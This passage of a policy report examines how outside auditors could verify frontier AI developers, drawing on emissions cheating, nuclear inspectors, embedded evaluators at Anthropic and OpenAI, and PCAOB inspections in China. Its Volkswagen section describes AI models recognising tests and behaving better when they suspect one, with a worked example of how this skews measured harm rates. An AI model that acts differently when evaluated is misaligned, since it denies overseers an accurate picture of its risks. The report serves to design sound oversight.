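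| 2. Moderate | Months; grey-box access, samples of logs and training data, records of computing use, interviews across the company | Careless testing; cherry-picked results | Sophisticated fraud; problems outside the sample | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3. High | Several years; white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, including major secret training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
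| 4. Very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, checks on hardware, unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues consider the third and fourth levels not yet feasible, and their dates for these levels assume that large investments begin soon. They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second for the most advanced developers. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level and $1 million or more at the second, and that the top two levels would cost several million dollars a year. A company with $500 million in revenue could afford any of these, so the main obstacles are a lack of methods and skilled people.

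Auditors under the Illinois act must decide whether a developer has followed its framework. A first-level audit can't detect a gap between documents and practice, so the act in effect calls for the second level without naming it.

Deeper access also helps auditors examine the right thing. Suppose Larkfield's public chatbot has strong filters, while its engineers use the same model without filters and let it run code on company servers. An audit of the chatbot could be accurate and still miss the greater danger. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

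### Protecting secrets without hiding the evidence

Larkfield has good reason to worry about letting people see its weights and training methods. But every way of protecting these secrets also limits what auditors can do.

| Method | What it keeps from thieves | What it can keep from auditors |
|---|---|---|
| On-site review on company computers | Files, which never leave the company's control | Privacy, since managers may be able to see which files the auditors open |
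| Limits on copying and notes | Details on an auditor's lost laptop | Evidence they need to defend a disputed finding |
| Split teams, each seeing part of the company's secrets | The whole picture, if one person leaks | Connections between the parts |
| Secure computing environments, which run auditors' tests and release only agreed results | The weights, which nobody can copy out | Anything unexpected that the agreed results leave out |
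| Cryptographic commitments, which fix a record's contents without revealing them | The record itself | The contents until the company reveals them, and any record it never committed to |

Secure computing environments look the most useful, because they let auditors run almost any test on the weights without possessing them. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. Brundage and colleagues say the environment should also stop the developer from watching the tests, because the developer could otherwise train its next model to pass them. OpenMined, which builds software for this purpose, has tried such a system with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute on chips that isolate a computation from the machine's owner. As of January 2026, it had tested the system only with small models that were not in commercial use.

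A cryptographic commitment lets auditors check that a company has not changed its test results since a given date. In January, for example, the company computes a hash of the results, with some random data added so that nobody can guess the contents, and gives the hash to the regulator. In June it shows the auditors the results and the random data. They compute the hash again, and if it matches, nobody has changed the results since January. The results could still have been false from the start. The company could also have committed to two versions and revealed only the better one, so the regulator should number every commitment and require the company to account for all of them.

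Limits on copying can also conflict with other legal duties. California will require registered auditors to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, according to Mondaq. An auditor who checked one framework for both states might have to keep documents that the developer would not let it remove. Storing them securely at the developer's office might satisfy both laws, as long as the developer could not open or delete them.

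### Voting machines and gambling machines

Manufacturers of voting machines already let outsiders read their proprietary source code. The federal Election Assistance Commission accredits private laboratories, and a manufacturer seeking federal certification gives one of them its code. The laboratory reviews the code, tests the machine and then builds a working program from the approved code under controlled conditions, a step called a "trusted build". Election officials can later compare the hash of that program with the hash of the software on their own machines.

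Auditors need access to the code and the skill to find problems in it. In 2007 California hired computer scientists to examine three voting systems that were already in use and had passed federal testing. They found serious security flaws in all three. The state withdrew its approval, then let counties use the machines under stricter conditions.

Gambling laboratories similarly read a slot machine's code and record its hash, so inspectors can check the machine on the casino floor against that record. But the people doing the checking can abuse their access. In the 1990s Ronald Harris, an engineer at Nevada's gambling regulator, used his job to plant cheating code in slot machines.

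Output tests can miss tampering, which is a good argument for examining the software that is actually installed. Eddie Tipton, the security director of an association that ran several American lotteries, made some winning numbers predictable on three days of the year. A laboratory had certified the random number generator, and testing its output on any other day would have revealed nothing wrong.

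AI auditors can use only some of these methods. They can't read weights as they would source code. They can't perform a trusted build because retraining a frontier model would be enormously expensive and probably wouldn't produce exactly the same weights. A hash can still identify a model file, but the model runs in Larkfield's data centre, so auditors can't go up to it and check it as they would a slot machine. Brundage and colleagues suggest building a statistical profile of the audited model's answers and comparing it with the model that customers use. Some chips can also sign a record of the software they have loaded, which would be harder for Larkfield to fake.

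### How Volkswagen's cars recognised a test

Even the right version of a product can behave differently in a laboratory than in normal use. Regulators traditionally tested a car's emissions on rollers, with the wheels turning and the car standing still. Volkswagen's diesel software detected these tests using signals including the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. It ran the pollution controls properly during a test and cut them back on the road.

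In 2013, West Virginia University researchers working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, was mostly within the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed when California's air regulator tested them on rollers.

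The results, published in May 2014, showed a problem but not its cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update, but California's regulator retested the cars and found that emissions were still too high. After regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 diesel models, Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had installed cheating software.

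AI models can also recognise tests. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed this awareness in about 13 percent of tests by an automated system, according to G4Media's *„Cred că mă testați”*, a Romanian account of a Guardian report. A model may also suspect a test without mentioning it. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the nonprofit Transluce, told Krywko that older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised who was questioning them, but that newer models' reasoning no longer shows this.

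How much a model's ability to recognise tests distorts an audit depends on how often it recognises them and what it does then. Suppose Larkfield's model would help a user plan an attack in 2 percent of relevant conversations, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 13 percent of tests, auditors will measure a rate of about 1.7 percent, close to the true rate. If it recognises 90 percent, they will measure 0.2 percent. A low average recognition rate could also hide a few important tests that the model nearly always recognises.

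The comparison with Volkswagen has limits. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the cheating software deliberately, while a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Researchers could also buy a Jetta and measure its exhaust on any road. The nearest equivalent for an AI auditor is examining real conversations, which contain private information and may include very few dangerous requests.

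Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge auditor, told Krywko that auditors should sample a model when it "doesn't think that you're looking". Steinhardt objected that watching real use doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems. Steinhardt is right that auditors can't wait for someone to ask for help with a bioweapon, but Chiodo's point still applies to test design. Auditors could take an ordinary work session, remove the personal details and add an opportunity to cause harm. With white-box access, they could also suppress the activations linked to recognising a test and see whether the model behaves worse.

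### Inspectors who stay in the building

Since the late 1970s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed its own inspectors at American nuclear plants, usually at least two per site. Federal rules give them office space and the same immediate access as regular employees, subject to security and safety checks. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming. The NRC moves inspectors to another site within seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

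A resident inspector can see work as it happens. An annual auditor could learn about Larkfield's eleven-day trial only from records, months after the engineers had finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells its services to AI developers and wants to do this work, but it is right about when the problem arose.

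Inspectors can still miss things. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the NRC had inspectors, discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. The owner later paid $28 million and admitted that employees had misled the agency about the state of the lid.

METR tested a version of this arrangement for AI in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that the evaluator found several that nobody had known about. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for six days. They couldn't query the model involved, and they had so much material that they gave much of the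 analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised "employee-like access" too. But in negotiations as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

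### What Anthropic and OpenAI have delivered

Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. The METR team isn't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto the team's findings but can demand redactions in defined categories, and METR can publicly question those redactions.

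METR's team at Anthropic can't share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic withholds its models' design because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it says it will try to share details when they really matter. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those on the lowest tier need its approval to publish.

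OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, covering four organisations on narrower terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will investigate whether models try to undermine OpenAI's safeguards. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but also plans to publish.

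The fourth organisation, Transluce, will spend six weeks reviewing some of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report. Transluce is taking no payment for the work.

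Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports a complaint from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, that assessors could talk only to approved staff and could not read internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors.

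Apollo may publish what it learns from OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If an employee described a cover-up, Apollo could follow the lead, but OpenAI could stop it from using the account itself as evidence by declining to confirm it. Apollo may still say that OpenAI declined.

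In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva. Either way, colleagues who read about the case may hesitate to talk to outside evaluators such as Apollo.

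Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's projects but concludes that they do not fulfil Altman's promise, and Transluce's description of its access strongly supports this. Anthropic has come much closer to what Altman promised, although it is withholding the design of its models and has given this access to only one organisation. Both companies chose their evaluators, and no law requires them to continue providing access. The NRC's inspectors work for the government and have a legal right of access.

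Evaluators could also grow friendly with the staff around them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that giving them desks inside the company was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Limiting how long each person stays, as the NRC does, would reduce the risk. An outside team should also carry out the annual audit, because embedded evaluators may hesitate to criticise safeguards they helped to improve.

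### Who should settle a dispute over access?

When Transluce asks for more access, OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, which is independent of management but still part of the organisation under examination. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers should grant every request unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and should share that reason with the evaluator. This is a good rule, but someone other than the developer has to judge whether the reason justifies refusal.

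That should be the job of the independent reviewer, who would have three working days to rule while the developer preserved the evidence. A statute could draw reviewers from a small panel of security engineers and lawyers. The regulator would appoint them and pay them from the levy on developers, and nobody could hear a case involving a recent client or employer. The procedure could work like this:

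1. Before the audit, the regulator publishes a standard list of what every developer must provide, including test results, access logs, queries to each model version and private interviews with any employee the auditors choose.
2. If the auditors ask for something else, the developer has one working day to provide it or give a specific reason for refusing and offer an alternative.
3. The auditors can accept the alternative or send the dispute straight to the panel.
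4. One panel member decides. The auditors must show that the evidence could change one of their conclusions, and the developer must show that providing it would create a particular danger. If a safer method would give the auditors the same evidence, the panel member chooses that method.
5. Either side can appeal to a court. An interview or a supervised reading goes ahead during the appeal, but a transfer of secret files waits, because nobody can take the files back once they have leaked.

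Suppose Larkfield refuses to reveal how its newest model is built because one of the auditors used to work for a competitor. The auditors say they need the design to judge whether Larkfield's monitoring would detect misbehavior by the model. The panel member could let a different auditor read the relevant pages at Larkfield's office and bar that auditor from working for competitors for a year. If the auditors had wanted the design only out of curiosity, the panel member would let Larkfield withhold it.

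Auditors might ask for too much if making requests has no downside for them. The panel could publish short decisions that leave out the company's secrets, so that later auditors would know which requests were likely to fail. The auditors' report should also list the requests that the company refused, as Transluce plans to do voluntarily at OpenAI.

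## How can audits work across borders?

An Illinois judge can fine Larkfield for hiding a log, but a fine would have little effect on a developer with no staff or money in the United States. Even a company that wants to cooperate may keep the log in a country whose law forbids sharing it. A company that sells in many countries may also have to give the same log to each government's auditors. Ziosi and her co-authors expect many governments to want confidence that a model has had appropriate safety testing before they allow its release.

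A government can pressure a foreign company by controlling its access to customers or investors. It usually needs the local government's consent to examine evidence abroad. Regulators can avoid repeating one another's audits only if they agree on what an audit should cover and trust the auditors.

### How China kept American inspectors out

The PCAOB has to inspect the auditors of companies listed in the United States, wherever those auditors work. It does so in more than 50 jurisdictions, but for over a decade the Chinese authorities obstructed its inspections in mainland China and Hong Kong.

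Chinese rules issued in 2009 kept auditors' working papers inside the country, and an accountant who sent them abroad risked breaking the law on state secrets. In 2012 the SEC brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the Big Four for withholding papers on companies it suspected of fraud. The firms replied that Chinese law forbade them to hand the papers over. An SEC judge barred them from auditing American-listed companies for six months, but they settled in 2015 for $500,000 each before the ban took effect. Punishing the auditors could not solve the problem, since they could not obey both governments.

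Negotiation didn't solve the problem either. PCAOB's *Statement on Delegation to China* announced talks in 2011 on a possible agreement. The Chinese authorities objected to inspections by a foreign agency, and the two sides discussed letting each country's inspectors observe the other's, according to The Accountant's *The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*. A PCAOB board member hoped these visits would build trust but did not expect them to replace inspections.

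Ten years later, China still insisted on reviewing the working papers before the PCAOB saw them, according to Flook (2021) in *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations*. Other countries had similar legal restrictions, but the PCAOB had reached agreements with more than 20 foreign authorities.

### The threat of delisting

In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that staff had invented about $300 million of sales. That December, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which requires the PCAOB to determine whether a foreign government is preventing it from fully inspecting audit firms. Companies that use the affected firms must make extra disclosures, and after three consecutive years the SEC must ban trading in their shares.

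The PCAOB made its first determinations against mainland China and Hong Kong in 2021, which started the countdown to delisting. More than 200 Chinese companies risked losing their American listings, according to *China sends regulators to Hong Kong to assist U.S. audit inspection* (Xie, Zhu and Li, 2022).

On 26 August 2022 the United States and China signed an agreement under which Chinese officials would no longer see audit evidence before American inspectors did. According to PCAOB (2022), the inspectors could choose firms and audits without consulting Chinese officials, see complete working papers and keep what they needed, and interview anyone involved in an audit.

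The PCAOB then sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks to test whether China would keep its promises. They picked types of audit that China had previously withheld, including audits of large state-owned companies. When one firm disclosed new information on the first day, they added another audit. They asked for documents in two batches, one halfway through and one at the end, and Chinese officials met both deadlines, according to PCAOB (2022). About ten Chinese officials joined the inspection, according to Xie and colleagues, so the Americans had full access but no privacy from the Chinese government. In December the PCAOB withdrew its determinations, and Congress shortened the countdown for any future ban to two years.

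The PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in all four audits its inspectors examined at KPMG's mainland China firm and in three of four at PwC's Hong Kong firm. The inspectors had chosen difficult audits, so these figures don't measure how common such deficiencies were. The PCAOB said it had found similar numbers in its first inspections in other countries.

Access also allowed the PCAOB to punish firms. In November 2023 it settled cases with three firms in China and Hong Kong (Gensler, 2023, *Statement on PCAOB Enforcement Actions Regarding China-based Firms*). The PCAOB's chair said that investigators could not have obtained the testimony they needed against one of them, Shandong Haoxin, without complete access (Williams, 2023, *Chair Williams Statement on the PCAOB’s Enforcement Orders Against China-Based Firms*). Between 2022 and 2025 the PCAOB finalised 66 disciplinary actions against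 foreign audit firms, more than in all its earlier years combined, according to figures in Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*.

The agreement still holds, but some American officials doubt how well it works. In February 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, told senators that the PCAOB's new members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement, according to Roland's *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (2026). In October Logothetis, the PCAOB's chairman, spent four days in China, where he watched an inspection in Shanghai and met senior officials in Beijing, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that the American side said it would not lower its inspection standards in China. If China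 blocks an inspection, the PCAOB can make a new determination, which would restart the countdown.

### When does the threat of losing a market work?

The United States had no power over Chinese regulators, but it could hurt companies those regulators wanted to protect. A fixed countdown to a ban made the threat more credible, because American investors owned many of the shares and officials with a free choice might have kept postponing it. China could also end the threat quickly by giving inspectors access, which would reveal mostly commercial information.

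Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, citing low trading volumes and the cost of staying listed. The timing suggests that China may also have wanted to remove some sensitive companies from American oversight. Governments will find it easier to open companies to foreign inspection if they can withdraw the most sensitive ones first.

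The same threat would probably work on a foreign AI developer that earned a third of its revenue from American subscribers, but it would have little effect on one that sold mainly at home or relied on government funding. A government that regarded a model as a military asset might give up every foreign customer to keep auditors out. The threat would also be weaker if American hospitals and businesses depended on the model, because a ban would hurt them too.

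Market access gives regulators the least leverage when a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download. The developer may earn nothing from the downloads, and a ban can't remove the copies. The Illinois General Assembly's definition of "deploy" covers making a model available for copying, so a large foreign developer that released its weights there could owe Illinois an annual audit. Collecting a fine from that developer would be harder. The state would have more power over a large American company that modified the model. The Illinois definitions can make such a company a frontier developer in its own right, and they count the computing used in the original training towards the threshold.

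Open weights let auditors run a model on their own computers without asking anyone. They could learn whether it helps users plan a cyberattack and how easily someone could remove its safety training. But they would learn nothing from the weights about a more powerful model that the developer had not released.

### One audit for five countries

Makers of medical devices used to face separate inspections from each country where they sold. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, which began full operation in 2017, one audit serves regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. The regulators jointly assess and monitor the private firms that do the audits. The manufacturer chooses and pays one of those firms.

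The auditors check the manufacturer against an international quality standard, ISO 13485, and the extra requirements of each country where it sells. They visit every year and repeat the full audit every third year.

They also grade each fault from 1 to 5 using a shared formula. A fault starts at 1 if it affects the device only indirectly, as poor staff training does, and at 3 if it affects the device directly, as failing to check a supplier's parts does. The auditors add a point if they found the same fault recently, another if the company has no written procedure, and another if faulty devices left the factory, to a maximum of 5. They must warn the regulators within five working days if they find one grade 5 fault, more than two grade 4 faults, fraud or a threat to public health.

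Each regulator then makes its own decision, so countries can share the evidence without agreeing on how much risk to accept. Canada requires most manufacturers to have a certificate from the programme. The FDA accepts the audit in place of a routine inspection but can still send its own inspectors if it suspects a problem. Brazil can use the report when deciding whether to approve a factory.

A shared audit also spreads one auditor's mistake to every country that relies on it. Suppose an audit has a 30 percent chance of missing a serious fault. If three countries commission separate audits and the mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 2.7 percent. With one shared audit, the chance stays at 30 percent. Real auditors tend to miss the same things, so this example exaggerates the benefit of separate audits, and there may not be enough frontier AI auditors to staff three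 teams. Regulators could recover some of the benefit by each repeating a different part of the shared audit.

### Trusting another country's inspectors

The United States and the EU avoid duplicate inspections of medicine factories in another way. Under a mutual recognition agreement that took effect in November 2017, the FDA can rely on a French inspection of a French factory, and European regulators can rely on the FDA's inspection of an American one. The inspectors are government officials who apply their own country's rules. Neither side has to accept the other's report, and each can still inspect factories in the other's territory.

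Regulators can take years to build this kind of trust. An earlier agreement from 1998 never worked for medicine factories. The FDA began reviewing European inspectorates in 2014 and did not recognise the last of the 28 national systems until July 2019. It had to be satisfied with how each country inspected, whereas under the single audit programme regulators jointly control the auditors.

Mutual recognition also depends on the home regulator being willing to find fault with its own industry. Before the two 737 MAX crashes, foreign aviation regulators relied heavily on the FAA's approval of the plane. Afterwards, the EU's regulator did its own review and test flights before letting the plane return to service in January 2021. A government that saw Larkfield as a national champion might similarly be lenient with it, and foreign users would bear some of the risk.

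### Larkfield in three countries

Suppose Larkfield has its headquarters in Chicago, runs its models in a data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and has millions of users in Germany. Illinois requires an annual audit, and the European Commission wants to know whether the newest model poses serious risks in the EU. The table shows where the auditors could face obstacles.

| Evidence | Where it is | What could block it | Possible solution |
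|---|---|---|---|
| Model design and source code | Chicago | Export controls, if an auditor is a foreign national | A licence obtained before the audit, or an auditor who doesn't need one |
| Access logs and the computers running the model | The Emirates | Local law, or a data centre operator that never agreed to an audit | Consent from the Emirati government, and audit rights in the hosting contract |
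| German users' conversations | The Emirates | EU data-protection law, which still applies | Review in an approved location, with only counts and anonymised examples leaving |
| Results of weapons tests | Chicago | Security clearance rules | Cleared officials examine the details and share their conclusions |

The AI Act requires a foreign company to appoint a representative in the EU before offering a general-purpose model there, so the Commission at least has someone in Europe to contact. The representative must keep a copy of the technical documents and cooperate with officials. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose EU-wide risks. Illinois asks a large developer for three contacts who can receive official questions, but doesn't require any of them to live in the state, hold records or have authority to answer.

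A representative can give auditors documents but can't let them into a data centre. Illinois could require Larkfield to secure audit rights from the data centre's operator before moving its models abroad, but it could not force the Emirates to admit the auditors. If the Emirates refused, Larkfield would have to send the logs elsewhere as its systems created them, or the auditors would have to report that they couldn't verify Larkfield's controls.

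Data protection and secrecy laws can block an audit even after everyone has agreed to it. The EU restricts transfers of personal data abroad, and letting an auditor in Chicago read a German user's messages remotely can count as a transfer. China forbids companies to give data stored there to foreign law enforcement agencies without official approval. This could affect even a private auditor, since its report may go to such an agency. Secure computing environments can let auditors test data where it is stored, but that won't help if local law forbids sharing the results with foreigners.

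The Illinois act lets a developer redact a published report to comply with federal or state law, but it doesn't mention foreign law. If Emirati law made part of the report secret, Larkfield would have to argue that that part was also a trade secret or a cybersecurity risk in order to redact it. This omission has an advantage, because a developer could otherwise move its records to a secretive country and redact whatever it liked.

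### Auditors with the wrong passport

Under American export rules, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country, even if it happens inside the United States. Letting the person look at a screen may be enough. Permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals. Whether this requires a licence depends on the technology and the country, so a British member of Larkfield's audit team might be able to read a file that a Chinese colleague could not.

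US export policy on model weights has been unstable. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, it said it would withdraw the rule. Other export controls can still cover related material, such as test results containing technical information about how to make a biological weapon.

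Larkfield could use these rules as an excuse by announcing in the last week of an audit that half the team needs licences. The regulator should make developers classify their material and apply for licences before the audit starts. It can also choose a team whose members are allowed to see what they need, although this shrinks an already small pool of experts.

A licence won't give an auditor access to classified files. Results from testing AI models on nuclear weapons may contain secrets that the United States seldom shares with foreigners. American officials could check those results and give foreign regulators a short conclusion. Friendly governments can share some of this work, as the American and British governments' AI safety institutes did in 2024 when they jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Governments that distrust each other would find this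 harder, because each would have to accept the other's conclusions without seeing the evidence.

### A single audit for Larkfield

A single private audit of Larkfield would work better than having the EU recognise American inspections. No American agency has a programme of inspecting frontier developers, but private auditors already have a role in Illinois and in the EU's code of practice. Officials from both places could approve one team, which would examine the access logs and test results once. The team would then tell Illinois whether Larkfield had followed its own framework, and tell the Commission how dangerous the model was and whether the precautions were good enough.

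The auditors should send the full report to all the regulators at the same time. The regulators could borrow the idea of grading faults, but not the medical formula. Under that formula, the skipped biology test would start at grade 3 and rise to 4 because Larkfield released the model. A single grade 4 fault would not trigger an early warning on its grade alone, although the auditors could still report a threat to public health. A scale for AI should give a missing test for catastrophic risk the top grade the first time it happens.

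The Emirates could take part as an observer or consent to the visit without taking part. It should not be able to choose which records the auditors see or remove anything from them first. The PCAOB was right to insist on those terms in China, because a host government that can veto evidence can make sure any audit finds nothing wrong.

### Which laws accept another audit?

Illinois can designate federal rules as equivalent to its own act, but not foreign ones. Larkfield's auditor could still reuse evidence gathered for the Commission, since the act doesn't require separate tests, but would have to write a report that met the state's requirements.

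To qualify under the Illinois act, a federal rule must require outside audits of both risk assessments and incident reporting. Illinois's own audit doesn't directly cover incident reporting, so, oddly, a federal rule that copied it exactly might not qualify. The act also sensibly makes breaking the designated federal rule a violation of Illinois law, so a developer can't use the federal route to escape state penalties.

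California's SB 53 has a narrower clause, which lets state officials accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. SB 813 tells officials to avoid duplicate work by accepting existing audits and assessments where practicable, but in the text on GovBuddy this applies only to the section on designating independent verification organizations. An auditor already assessed by another body might therefore have less to prove when it applies. Developers gain little directly, because California doesn't require them to be audited.

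An Illinois audit would not satisfy the EU by itself. Larkfield could pass in Illinois by following a weak framework, but the EU requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce those models' risks. The AI Act has no procedure for treating a foreign audit of a frontier model as proof of compliance. For high-risk products such as medical devices, it allows foreign assessment bodies to act as notified bodies if their country has an agreement with the EU.

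The same American firm could still do much of the work for both. If the firm tested the model for dangerous abilities and met the code of practice's conditions for independent evaluators, Larkfield could use those tests in Europe and the compliance findings in Illinois. The Commission could also ask for the full Illinois report, including the passages Larkfield removed from the copy it sent to the state, because the AI Act lets the Commission demand information it needs to judge whether a developer complies.
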